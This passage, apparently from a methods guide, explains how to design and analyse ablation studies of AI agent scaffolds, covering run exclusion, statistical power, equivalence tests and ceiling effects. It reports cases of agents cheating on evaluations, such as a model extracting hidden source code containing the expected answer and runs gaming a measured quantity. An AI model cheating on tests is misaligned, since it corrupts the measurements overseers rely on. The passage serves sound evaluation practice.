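A component added to an agent may contain test answers. HAL's researchers used a customer-service scaffold that put worked examples in the prompt. After spending about $1,000 on runs, they searched the transcripts and found that some of the examples came from the test set, so they discarded all the results. In an ablation, those examples would probably have looked very effective.

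Evaluators also have to decide how to score a run in which the agent cheats. METR (2026) faced this problem in June, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. On one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time:

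| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

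METR believes that the prompts in a scaffold can affect how often a model cheats. If so, a prompt ablation can change the cheating rate as well as the ability it is meant to measure. Suppose the baseline solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly and cheats on 4 more, while the arm with added coaching solves 38 honestly and cheats on 12. Coaching raises the score by 6 points if cheating counts as success and lowers it by 2 if cheating counts as failure. Discarding the cheating runs leaves coaching with 38 of 88 and the baseline with 40 of 96, a gain of 1.5 points for coaching. Whether coaching appears to help depends on how cheating is scored, so the evaluator has to choose the scoring rule before comparing the arms.

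### Which runs to exclude or repeat

METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines, an early attempt to set rules for failed runs, divided failures by how easily someone could fix them. Spurious failures, such as refusals and software bugs, had a simple fix that would work on almost any task. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept, had no obvious fix. METR also recognised tradeoffs, where a fix that helped on one task might hurt performance on another. For example, an agent that checks every step may avoid mistakes but run out of tokens.

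METR told evaluators to correct every spurious failure, even on the final test. They could repair the fault and then either rerun the task or continue from where it occurred, or they could count the run as a success. They were to work on real failures only with the development tasks and leave any that remained in the test uncorrected. They could treat tradeoffs either way.

Those rules suit an evaluator who wants one agent's highest plausible score, but in an ablation they can erase the effect being measured. METR's examples of spurious failures include an agent that submits its answer without checking it despite having plenty of tokens left, and one suggested fix is a reminder to check. If that reminder is the component under test, correcting such failures by hand in the baseline removes the reminder's advantage.

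In an ablation, the cause of a failure is a better basis for deciding whether to repeat a run than how easy the failure is to fix. The evaluator can repeat the run if the cause was unrelated to the component being ablated.

| What the transcript shows | What to do in every arm |
|---|---|
| Provider outage or crashed machine, unrelated to the component | Repeat the run, whatever its score |
| Faulty grader or missing task file | Repair it and repeat the task in all arms, or drop the task from all arms |
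| Component never loaded | Repair it and repeat the whole arm |
| Agent ignored the component | Keep the run and report the rate of use |
| Component crashed the run or filled the context | Keep it as a failure |
| Refusal | Keep it as a failure, or change the prompt in all arms and repeat them |
| Cheating | Apply the rule chosen in advance and report the result under the alternatives |

Some causes are hard to classify. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro had roughly three times as many API failures in ExploitBench's coaching arm, so excluding them as bad luck could hide a harmful effect of coaching. When the cause is unclear, the evaluator should report the comparison both with and without the affected runs.

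The rule for repeating runs must be the same in every arm because a repeat is another chance to succeed. Suppose two arms each solve 40 of 100 tasks, and the evaluator repeats 15 failures in the new arm because they look like bad luck. If each repeat has a 40% chance of success, the new arm gains 6 tasks on average, even if the addition being tested does nothing. Repeating every run hit by the same fault in both arms, including successful runs, removes this bias. It also helps to hide the score and the name of the arm from whoever decides on exclusions. Tool calls often reveal the arm, so the most reliable rules depend on something a program can detect, such as an error code from the provider.

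## How many runs are needed to detect an effect

After settling which runs count, the evaluator has to decide whether the difference between two arms could be due to chance. Suppose a plain agent solves 25 of 50 tasks, and the same agent with a debugger solves 31. Some of this 12-point gain may be luck in individual runs, and some may come from the choice of tasks, if a debugger happens to help more on these 50 than on most tasks. Running each task more times reduces only the error from luck in individual runs.

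### Variation between runs and between tasks

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the first kind prediction noise and the second data noise. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured prediction noise on 500 software repairs. They ran three models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word), ten times each. The best and worst scores from ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation was typically 1.5 points.

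Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove this noise, because the servers' arithmetic still varies slightly and one different word can change everything after it. Two runs of one task matched for 93 tokens and then diverged. One searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded. Zero temperature can also change the agent being tested, and it cut one model's score from 31.4% to 20.4% with the same standard deviation.

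Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that combines the two kinds of noise. With *n* tasks and *K* runs of each, the variance of an arm's score is:

(*V* + *W*/*K*) / *n*

*V* is the variance of the tasks' true success rates, and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same task. If the success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, *V* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6, which gives these standard errors:

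| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 7.1 points |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 4.5 points |
| 50 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 4.1 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.2 points |

Running both arms of an ablation on the same tasks largely cancels out differences in difficulty, but the addition's effect still varies from task to task. A debugger may help an agent solve five of 50 tasks and make no difference on the other 45. Running each task a hundred times would measure the debugger's effect on those 50 very precisely, but would not show how often a debugger would help on other tasks.

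In one of Miller's examples, two models answer the same 198 questions. Going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, unlimited answers would only reduce it to 6.6. (Miller's assumptions actually imply 12.9, 6.8 and 5.7, because of an arithmetic slip, but the pattern is the same.)

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend nine runs per arm to detect a difference of 2 points and 36 to detect 1 point. These figures account only for run-to-run noise on a fixed set of 500 tasks. That many runs are enough to show that one scaffold is better on those tasks, but not that it would be better on similar tasks.

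### An exact test on the tasks that change

Both arms run the same versions of the same tasks, so the evaluator can compare them task by task if she keeps each result. Jarmak rejected this kind of comparison in one of her own designs because one arm received a modified copy of the code, which made its tasks different even though their names matched.

The 50 tasks from the debugger example might break down like this:

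| | Solved with debugger | Failed with debugger |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without debugger | 23 | 2 |
| Failed without debugger | 8 | 17 |

Forty tasks have the same outcome in both arms, so they don't favour either one. The other ten changed, with eight gains and two losses. If the debugger has no effect, each changed task is as likely to be a gain as a loss. The probability of *k* losses among *m* changed tasks is then C(*m*, *k*) / 2^*m*, where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tasks from *m*.

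The exact McNemar test adds up the probabilities of results at least as lopsided as the one observed, then doubles the total because the imbalance could have gone either way. If *s* is the smaller of the two counts:

*p* = 2 × [C(*m*, 0) + C(*m*, 1) + … + C(*m*, *s*)] / 2^*m*

Here *m* is 10 and *s* is 2, so *p* = 2 × (1 + 10 + 45) / 1,024 = 0.11. A debugger with no effect would produce an imbalance at least this large about 11% of the time, so the result is not significant at the usual 5% level.

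The totals of 25 and 31 don't determine the *p*-value. They could come from six gains and no losses, which gives *p* = 0.03, or from 16 gains and ten losses, which gives *p* = 0.33. At least six tasks must change for the test to reach the 5% level, since even five gains and no losses give *p* = 0.06.

The test assumes that chance affects each task independently. Jarmak cites a study that compared one score from each of two identical machine-learning systems and found "significant" differences in up to 26% of comparisons. Each system had been trained only once, and random variation in that training affected every test item. The same can happen in an ablation if a model writes the coaching text once and the agent uses it on all tasks. The test result then applies only to that text and can't be generalized to the method of writing it.

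### Using all the repeats

An evaluator with several runs of each task averages the results within each task before comparing arms. A task solved in two of five baseline runs and four of five debugger runs has a difference of 40 percentage points. Counting a task as solved if any run succeeds would instead measure whether the agent can solve it at least once in five tries. The estimated effect is the average of the per-task differences, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of tasks. If the average is 10 points and the standard deviation is 24, the standard error over 50 tasks is 3.4 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 17 points.

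She can also get the interval by resampling, known as the bootstrap:

1. Draw 50 tasks at random from the 50, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each task drawn, keep all of its runs from both arms together.
3. Calculate the average difference.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling individual runs instead of tasks would count repeated runs of the same task as independent evidence. If each of the 50 tasks in the table gave the same result in all ten runs, pooling the runs would turn eight gains and two losses into 80 and 20. The *p*-value would fall from 0.11 to about one in a billion, even though the evaluator had tested no additional tasks.

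Closely related tasks cause the same problem. If ten tasks concern bugs in one program, she should resample all ten as a unit. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on a reading benchmark with many questions per passage. Llewellyn and Gray's *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* infers unlabelled groups from the similarity of the prompts.

The bootstrap needs enough units to resample. In a reinforcement-learning experiment that Jarmak cites, when there were fewer than ten runs, its false-positive rate was about 10% instead of 5%.

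### Sample sizes for a rise from 50% to 60%

To choose the number of tasks, the evaluator sets the smallest effect worth detecting (*δ*), the false-positive rate and the power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, the formulas use the constants 1.96 and 0.84 from the normal distribution.

If the arms run on different tasks, with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of tasks in each arm is:

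*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *δ*²

For a rise from 50% to 60%, this is 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385 tasks per arm and 770 runs in total.

If both arms run on the same tasks, the answer depends on *d*, the share of tasks that change outcome:

*n* = [1.96√*d* + 0.84√(*d* − *δ*²)]² / *δ*²

Suppose 20% of tasks change, with 15% gains and 5% losses. The formula then gives about 155 tasks, or 310 runs across the two arms. The exact test is a little stricter than this approximation, so 170 tasks would be safer. The saving shrinks as more tasks change:

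| Share of tasks that change outcome | Tasks needed to detect a 10-point gain |
|---|---|
| 15% | 116 |
| 20% | 155 |
| 30% | 234 |
| 50% | 391 |

At 50%, the arms agree no more often than two unrelated agents with these success rates would, so pairing gains nothing.

Many of the changes are noise. If tasks vary independently, the typical standard deviation in Bjarnason and colleagues' data implies that two identical runs disagree on about 22% of tasks, so the 20% assumption is slightly optimistic for agents like theirs. Running the baseline twice in a pilot gives a better estimate and also tests the analysis, which should find no difference between the two sets of runs.

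Repeating runs helps most when tasks are scarce. In the 155-task example, suppose half of the variance in the per-task differences between arms comes from run-to-run randomness. With three runs per task in each arm, about 100 tasks would be enough, but they would take about 300 runs per arm instead of roughly 150. If new tasks are easy to obtain, it is better to add tasks before repeating runs.

Smaller effects take more tasks to detect. If 20% of tasks change outcome between the two conditions, detecting a gain of 5 points takes about 626 tasks, four times as many as a gain of 10. Fifty tasks with one run each can reliably detect only gains of about 17 points or more.

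Underpowered tests also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 50 tasks and one run each, a net gain must be at least six tasks, or 12 points, to be significant under the exact test. If the true gain is 5 points, every significant gain is more than twice that size.

Jarmak recommends setting *δ* before seeing results, to the smallest change that would alter the decision. Calculating power afterwards from the observed effect is circular, because a small observed effect always makes the test look weak.

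### When a component is safe to drop

A non-significant result is a poor reason to remove the debugger. In the 50-task example, ten tasks changed, and the same coin-toss reasoning gives a 95% interval of 44% to 97% for the share of those changes that are gains. That corresponds to an effect between −2 and +19 percentage points, so the debugger could be slightly harmful or very helpful.

To justify dropping a component, the evaluator first states a margin, the largest benefit she is willing to lose. She then checks whether the confidence interval for the component's effect rules out a benefit that large. An equivalence test also checks whether the interval rules out an equally large harm. At the 5% level, the test shows equivalence if the whole 90% interval lies between −margin and +margin. An interval from −2 to +4 points therefore shows equivalence with a margin of 5 points but not with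 a margin of 3.

An evaluator who only wants to know whether removing a component would lower the score too much can test in one direction. Suppose the component does nothing and 20% of tasks change outcome by chance. Ruling out a benefit of 5 percentage points with 80% power then takes about 495 tasks, and showing equivalence in both directions takes about 685. Many evaluators won't have that many tasks, in which case the test is inconclusive.

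The equivalence margin should depend on the decision. If an agent solves 46% of hacking tasks and the danger threshold is 50%, a component worth 4 points could bring it to the threshold, so a margin of 5 points is too wide. Choosing the margin after seeing the results would let the evaluator pick one wide enough to contain the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) builds on earlier work that fixed its equivalence bounds in advance, and keeps that work's null test, which compares two samples from the same model.

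A Bayesian analysis can address the question more directly by giving the probability that two systems are practically equivalent. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) describes one such method. An evaluator could use it to report, for example, a 92% probability that the debugger adds less than 3 points.

### Many comparisons and lucky winners

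Testing ten useless components at the 5% level gives a 40% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its threshold.

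Suppose five components give *p*-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.040 and 0.300. Without correction, four are significant at the 0.05 level. Holm's thresholds begin at 0.0100, 0.0125 and 0.0167, so only the first two pass. Every model, budget and difficulty tier tested separately adds to the number of tests that need correction, and so does each early look at the results. Checking the results five times during a study and stopping as soon as *p* falls below 0.05 raises the false-positive rate to about 14%.

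These corrections make it easier to miss a useful component, which is the worse error in a safety evaluation. The evaluator can use the corrected results to support claims about which components help, but still keep components with unclear effects in the scaffold she uses to estimate the model's highest capability.

Correcting *p*-values does not fix an inflated score. As with the 20 coaching prompts, the highest-scoring of several equally good scaffolds looks better than it is until the evaluator reruns it. With ten scaffolds and run-to-run noise of 1.5 points, the top score is inflated by an average of about 2.3 points, which is as large as many published improvements.

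Preregistration lets readers check whether the evaluator followed these rules. Before the main runs, she publishes or timestamps a plan that lists the arms, tasks, number of runs, main comparison, margin, correction, exclusion rules and stopping rule. She can still explore the data afterwards, but she labels any exploratory finding as a hypothesis for the next experiment.

### Sparse data and HiBayES

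Sometimes there are only a few tasks of the kind that matters. Analysing eight cryptography tasks alone gives a very noisy estimate, while pooling them with everything else hides any difference between task types. A hierarchical model offers a compromise called partial pooling, in which each group's estimate moves towards the overall average, and noisier estimates move further. In a simple case:

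pooled estimate = overall effect + *w* × (group effect − overall effect)

*w* = (spread between groups)² / [(spread between groups)² + (group's standard error)²]

Suppose a debugger's overall effect is 5 points and the true effects in different groups of tasks typically differ from that by about 5 points. The measured gain on the eight cryptography tasks is 25 points with a standard error of 15, so *w* is 0.1 and the estimate shrinks to 7 after pooling. The measured gain on a group of 80 web tasks is 10 points with a standard error of 5, so *w* is 0.5 and the pooled estimate is 7.5.

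*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from AISI, applies such models to AI evaluations and recommends them even for fewer than 20 data points. One of its examples is effectively an ablation of reasoning effort. Four AI models attempted the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, with about ten repeats per task and a total of 11,650 observations. Only o1 and o3-mini ran at more than one effort level.

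On most tasks, the agents either always succeeded or always failed. Luettgau and colleagues therefore used a Beta-Binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate drawn from a shared distribution. This model fitted the data better than an ordinary binomial model. They estimate that more reasoning helped o3-mini at every difficulty level and o1 on easy and medium tasks.

They also conclude that more reasoning was "not effective" for o1 on hard tasks because the interval for that effect includes zero, but the interval leaves open a useful gain. In their comparison of model fit, the better-fitting model differs from the null model both in including reasoning effort and in using the Beta-Binomial distribution, so its better fit can't be attributed to reasoning effort alone.

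The framework's equivalence rule is not a safe basis for dropping components. Under this rule, two systems are equivalent if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's, with no margin set for how much they may differ. Suppose two arms each solve five of ten tasks. Their intervals are identical, so they count as equivalent, although the true difference could easily be 30 percentage points. The evaluator should instead use the fitted model to calculate the probability that the difference lies within a margin she has chosen.

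Luettgau and colleagues say their approach needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because a single statistical model estimates all the effects together. Partial pooling shrinks estimates that are extreme by chance toward the average, but only for the effects the model pools. It doesn't correct for an evaluator trying several statistical models and reporting the most favourable one.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models with three simpler methods. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resampled whole groups. This stability is useful when data are scarce, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a strong prior (the assumptions built into the model before it is fitted to data)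 also keeps estimates from changing.

HiBayES's GAIA model, for example, uses a prior that difficulty levels differ by only about 0.1 on the log-odds scale, or 2.5 percentage points near a success rate of 50%. Thousands of observations can override that prior, but 50 may be too few. An evaluator with 50 observations should refit the model with a wider prior and report both results if the conclusion changes.

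## Ceiling and floor effects on saturated tasks

Tasks that the baseline agent nearly always solves are saturated. They produce a ceiling effect because they leave little room for improvement, and extra runs don't change that. If the baseline succeeds in a share *p* of its runs, an addition can raise the success rate by at most 1 − *p*. With a baseline of 70%, that is 30 percentage points. With a baseline of 100%, it is zero, so the addition can only match the baseline or lower the score. A floor effect occurs when every arm scores near zero. A harmful component then can't lower the score much, and a helpful one may not help enough to solve any task.

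### How much room the tasks leave

Suppose a plain agent always solves 60 of 100 tasks and has a 30% success rate on the other 40. Adding a debugger raises that rate to 50%, so the expected total goes from 72 tasks to 80. The gain is 20 points on the unsaturated tasks but only 8 points overall. If only 10 of the 100 tasks were unsaturated, the same debugger would add 2 points overall, and an evaluator who disregards gains below 5 points would drop it.

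This dilution affects a paired test less than it affects the estimated effect. The exact test excludes tasks with the same outcome in both arms, so eight gains and no losses give *p* = 0.008 regardless of how many saturated tasks the suite contains. But the evaluator has still used 60% of her runs on tasks that could not show a gain.

A perfect score also doesn't prove that the agent is perfectly reliable. ExploitBench, whose lowest tier is saturated, has 41 bugs. An agent with a true success rate of 93% would succeed on all 41 about 5% of the time (0.93⁴¹ ≈ 0.05), so 93% is the one-sided 95% lower bound after such a result. At that rate, the next 41 runs would include about three failures on average. If those runs were the arm with a new tool, the tool would look harmful even if it had no effect.

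The real ceiling can be lower than 100% because some tasks are faulty. İşcan excluded one of 164 programming problems because a bug in its test made it incompatible with the reference solution. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) cites an audit of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer-use tasks, in which about one in six runs marked as failures should have passed. If an agent solves 94 of 100 tasks and four of the other six are impossible, it can improve by at most 2 points rather than 6.

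### Ceilings created by best-of-k scoring

Best-of-k scoring counts a task as solved if any of *k* runs succeeds. With independent runs, it turns a success rate of *p* into 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which can create a ceiling where single runs had none. The opposite rule counts a task only if all *k* runs succeed, which gives *p*^*k*. With *k* = 3:

| Scoring rule | From 80% to 95% per run | From 2% to 5% per run |
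|---|---|---|
| Average of single runs | 80% to 95% (15 points) | 2% to 5% (3 points) |
| Best of three | 99.2% to 99.99% (0.8 points) | 5.9% to 14.3% (8.4 points) |
| All three succeed | 51.2% to 85.7% (34.5 points) | Both about 0% |

Best-of-three compresses small differences when the success rate is above about 42% and stretches them below that. It adds no information in either case, because it uses the same runs as the average. The average is the better score for an ablation, since readers can't recover a 15-point difference in averages from two published best-of-three scores of 99%. Best-of-three is the right score for measuring what an attacker with three tries could achieve. A ceiling is then a real finding, because the added tool, prompt or coaching makes almost no difference once the attacker can retry.

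### Null results with no room for a gain

İşcan tested the Popperian prompt on Claude Sonnet 4.6, looking for a gain of at least 5 points. The model solved 155 of 163 problems (95.1%) without the prompt, so the largest possible gain was 4.9 points. With the prompt it solved 156, gaining three problems and losing two. Given those two losses, the result would not have been significant even if the model had gained all eight problems it missed without the prompt (*p* = 0.11).

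İşcan correctly describes the result as a non-detection limited by the ceiling, but also declares the prompt equivalent to no prompt within 5 points. An equivalence test is a weak check here because the prompt could not have raised scores by more than 5 points on these problems. The 95% interval for the gain runs from −1.8 to +3.1 points. The upper end is more than 60% of the largest possible gain, so the prompt might still prevent most of the model's remaining failures.

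A series of models shows the same benchmark losing its ability to separate scaffolds. Shah (2026), in *SimGuide*, gave agents 47 planning tasks in which the right plan depends on a user's preferences, some of which conflict. The main format listed the preferences for each part of the user's life separately, with a rule for resolving conflicts. Shah compared it with five alternatives, one of which added a worked example to each preference. A comparison counts as resolved if the measured difference is larger than the smallest one the test could detect with 80% power. Scores are out of 100:

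| Model | Tasks with a perfect score in the main format | Comparisons resolved | Gain from worked examples | Smallest detectable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 of 47 | 5 of 5 | 9.4 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 47 | 3 of 5 | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35 of 47 | 2 of 5 | 0.2 | 1.7 |

In the last column, the test looks most sensitive for Claude only because Claude scores 100 on most tasks in both arms, so the differences hardly vary and the standard error is small. The test can rule out a gain of more than about 2 points on these tasks, but it provides almost no evidence about harder ones. For this model, Shah advises relying on the number of tasks at the ceiling instead.

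Shah could resolve only two comparisons for Claude, and in both the alternative scored well below the ceiling. Claude scored 95.4 with the main format, 81.0 with only examples of the user's past decisions, and 53.5 with no information about the user. A leave-one-out test can therefore still find parts that a saturated scaffold needs, even though the ceiling hides improvements.

Shah generated the worked examples from preferences the prompt already stated, so they may have failed to help Claude because a strong model had nothing to learn from them. Only harder tasks could distinguish this explanation from a ceiling effect.

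Agents can also get similar scores because a benchmark has too few tasks to distinguish them, even when they are below its ceiling. Dong and colleagues found no significant difference between any two of the ten best agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, although those agents still had room to improve. Their scores spanned 3.6 points, but the test could reliably detect only differences of about 6.3 points or more. Adding tasks of the same difficulty would help distinguish these agents, but it would not help if they were at a ceiling.

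### Separating ceilings from useless components

*From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* (2026) introduces SkillAudit, a method for testing published "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. It tested 226 skills on up to three scenarios each. Agents ran each scenario with and without the skill, and a model graded the results against a checklist. Ceiling scenarios, in which the agent passes every item without the skill, made up 23.9% to 50.3% of the total, depending on the agent and model, even though SkillAudit is designed to generate tasks that the agent can't do without the skill.

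The results for the Codex agent with GPT-5.4, grouped by the baseline's score, show the dilution:

| Baseline score | Scenarios | Average gain from the skill | No change | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 93 | 64.8 points | 2.2% | 0% |
| 50% to 80% | 166 | 26.9 points | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| Above 80% | 384 | 3.4 points | 67.2% | 4.7% |
| All | 643 | 18.3 points | 41.8% | 3.9% |

The skill made no difference in about 269 scenarios, and about 258 of those were in the top group. The skill had plenty of room to help but changed nothing in only about 11 scenarios. An evaluator who saw only the overall 41.8% would greatly overestimate how often skills are useless.

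The gains in the separate groups are less reliable than they look, because each condition ran only once and the baseline run that determined a scenario's group was also used to calculate its gain. A scenario that did badly by chance at baseline fell into the bottom group and would probably have improved on a second run even without a skill. This regression to the mean probably makes the 64.8 figure too high and the 3.4 figure too low.

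### Harder tasks and graded credit

Shah recommends harder tasks instead of more of the same ones. Even with a thousand tasks, a baseline that solves 99% of them leaves room for a gain of only 1 percentage point. But harder tasks can replace a ceiling effect with a floor effect, and they may require different abilities, in which case the evaluation would measure something different.

Dong and colleagues show that raising the pass mark on a task can reduce a ceiling effect but create a floor effect. They re-scored released results from eight benchmarks, including ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which each program earns a numerical score. When passing meant matching the median human contestant, the ten best models released after 2025 were statistically tied. When it meant matching the contest winner, those ten split into two groups, but 89% of the models released by the end of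 2025 scored zero on every contest. The study did not test new tasks, so a benchmark with a wider range of difficulty might better distinguish among both strong and weak models.

Their preferred remedy is graded credit, which uses the measured quantity instead of reducing it to a pass or fail. If *J* is the quantity, such as how many times faster a program runs after the agent's changes, the score is:

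*s* = log(*J* / baseline) / log(*J* / baseline at the reference)

The denominator is the same calculation for a reference solution, so matching the reference scores 1. Scores are capped at 3 and can't go below 0, and a run that fails the basic validity check gets 0. Suppose the original program has a speed of 1 and an expert's reference solution has a speed of 4. A speed of 2 then scores 0.5, and a speed of 8 scores 1.5. If a profiling tool raises the agent's speed from 4 to 8, its graded score rises by 0.5, but its result on a pass/fail test with a pass mark of 4 doesn't change.

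On ALE-Bench, this score separated the same ten recent models into three groups. Partial credit capped at the median human's performance left them tied, because the differences between them were above that level. At a floor, credit below the reference is needed to tell models apart.

Graded credit only works on some tasks. Only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 measure a quantity suitable for it, and Dong and colleagues found no such tasks in their samples from three other benchmarks. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions where pass/fail scoring already separated the best models, graded credit sorted the models into one fewer group than pass/fail scoring did. Agents can also game the measured quantity. In a rerun of 13 Terminal-Bench tasks, two runs passed by cheating, and both stood out on that quantity. The study also compared models rather than components. Evaluators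 using this method need a quantity that is relevant to their decision. In a hacking task, for example, how far the attack got usually matters more than how fast the agent's code runs.

### Cost, time and tighter budgets

When every arm succeeds, cost can still differ. In *Taming Scylla*, Villmow (2026) asked Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write a program that prints "Hello, World!" at seven scaffold levels, from an empty prompt to a scaffold with 61 skills, 44 helper agents and every tool. All seven programs worked, and three Claude judges gave them average scores between 0.943 and 0.983. The cost ranged from $0.065 to $0.247, a factor of 3.8, and the fullest scaffold had both the highest cost and the lowest score.

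The low score is weak evidence that the fullest scaffold did worse. Each level ran once, and the 0.04 gap between the best and worst scores is about as large as the average disagreement between two judges on the same program. The judges took points off for things like leftover cache files, not for faulty output.

The cost figures also need care. Villmow credits the cheapest level's saving to loading only selected features, but that level used about as many total tokens as the three leanest other levels. It was cheaper because it reused more text that the provider had already processed, some of which may have been cached by the five levels that ran before it. The comparison between the fullest scaffold and the empty prompt is more convincing, since the fullest scaffold used 1.9 times as many tokens.

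Cost per success is harder to interpret when the arms solve different tasks. Suppose the baseline solves 60 easy tasks at $1 each, and an agent with a debugger solves the same 60 at the same cost plus 20 harder ones at $4 each. The agent's average cost per solved task is $1.75, so the debugger looks wasteful even though it made no task more expensive. Comparing costs only on tasks that both arms solved avoids this problem but ignores the 20 extra tasks. Similarly, Dong and colleagues report cost separately from quality because cost differences between tied models in the same scaffold mostly reflected token prices and wordiness, not ability.

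A tighter token budget can bring success rates down from the ceiling. Suppose a baseline agent and an agent with code search both solve every task within 10 million tokens, but within 1 million the baseline solves 55% and the agent with search solves 75%. The evaluator can read this gap from the curves of success against budget, but it shows only that search lets the agent solve tasks with fewer tokens. A low cap also hides the benefit of components that help late in a run.

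### Rescaling the gain

Another remedy is to divide the gain by the room available:

normalised gain = (new rate − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

A rise from 50% to 70% and a rise from 95% to 97% both give a normalised gain of 0.4, meaning that the addition removed 40% of failures. Normalising can reverse a conclusion. In the SkillAudit tests, skills added 24.8 points for Codex with GPT-5.1, whose baseline score was 63.0%, and 16.4 points for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, whose baseline was 79.9%. *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* concludes that skills are less useful to stronger models. But the normalised gains are 0.67 for Codex and 0.82 for Claude Code, so skills removed a larger share of the stronger model's failures. Both descriptions are correct, and the evaluator has to choose the one that fits her question before seeing the results.

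The normalised gain is mostly noise when the baseline is close to the ceiling. With a baseline of 98 tasks out of 100, a score of 99 gives +0.5 and a score of 97 gives −0.5, although each differs from the baseline by a single task. If the baseline is 100%, the formula divides by zero.

The logit, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), has similar faults. It is infinite at 0% and 100%, so analysts often add half a success and half a failure to each arm. With that correction, an improvement from 98 to 100 successes in 100 tasks is as large on the logit scale as one from 50% to 84%. Rescaling can help compare effects across difficulty levels, but this improvement still rests on only two extra successes, so the evaluator should print the raw counts beside the rescaled figure.

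### Choosing tasks of middling difficulty

An evaluator can also leave out tasks that give little information about an agent's ability. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) keeps only tasks that earlier agents solved 30% to 70% of the time. In a standard statistical model of test questions, the information a task gives about ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate. This product is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and about 0.05 at 95%. On most of the benchmarks tested, the rule cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and kept the ranking of agents largely intact.

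Tasks have to be selected using separate runs from those in the ablation. Suppose each of 100 tasks has a true success rate of 90%, and the evaluator runs the baseline three times and keeps the tasks with one or two successes. She will keep about 27 tasks, with an average baseline score of 63% in those runs. Their true success rate is still 90%, so an agent with a useless addition will solve about 90% of them and appear to gain 27 points. If she selects the tasks from one set of baseline runs and then does new runs for both arms, the false gain disappears.

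Shah's data show how large this error can be. Tasks with more room for improvement seemed to benefit more from worked examples, with a correlation of 0.48 when Shah measured the room from the same scores used to calculate the gain. The correlation fell to 0.24 when Shah estimated the room from other arms. Ndzomga avoids a similar bias by never using the agent under test to select the tasks.

Even done properly, the method has drawbacks for an ablation. Ndzomga tested whether the smaller set preserves rankings, not whether it preserves a component's effect. Predictions of actual scores also became much worse for scaffolds outside the selection data. Some benchmarks have too few suitable tasks; SciCode has only four. The rule also removes tasks that the baseline never solves, where a new tool might matter most. An evaluator can put most of her runs into the middle band but should still run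 some of the hardest tasks.

### Floors

An agent that fails all 41 runs could still have a true success rate of up to 7%, by the same calculation as for 41 successes. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts at the task would succeed at least once about 52% of the time.

Floors dilute effects just as ceilings do, and they can hide an addition that solves only part of a problem. Suppose a hacking task requires finding a flaw and then exploiting it. A search tool raises the chance of finding the flaw from 10% to 60%, but the agent never manages to exploit it, so it scores zero with or without the tool. If a later model can write the exploit, the tool will make a large difference. A floor is therefore more dangerous than a ceiling in a safety evaluation, because it can hide most of the progress towards a capability, whereas an evaluator who sees a ceiling already knows the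 capability is there.

The remedies mirror those for ceilings. She can use easier tasks, raise the budget, score the two steps separately, or tell both arms where the flaw is and report the score as hinted. Best-of-k scoring also helps. Scoring the best of eight attempts instead of a single attempt raised the baseline of İşcan's small model from 5.5% to 34.8%, which left room to measure losses as well as gains. Without that room, a summariser that deletes essential information will look harmless, because the agent fails the tasks anyway.

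### What saturated tasks are still good for

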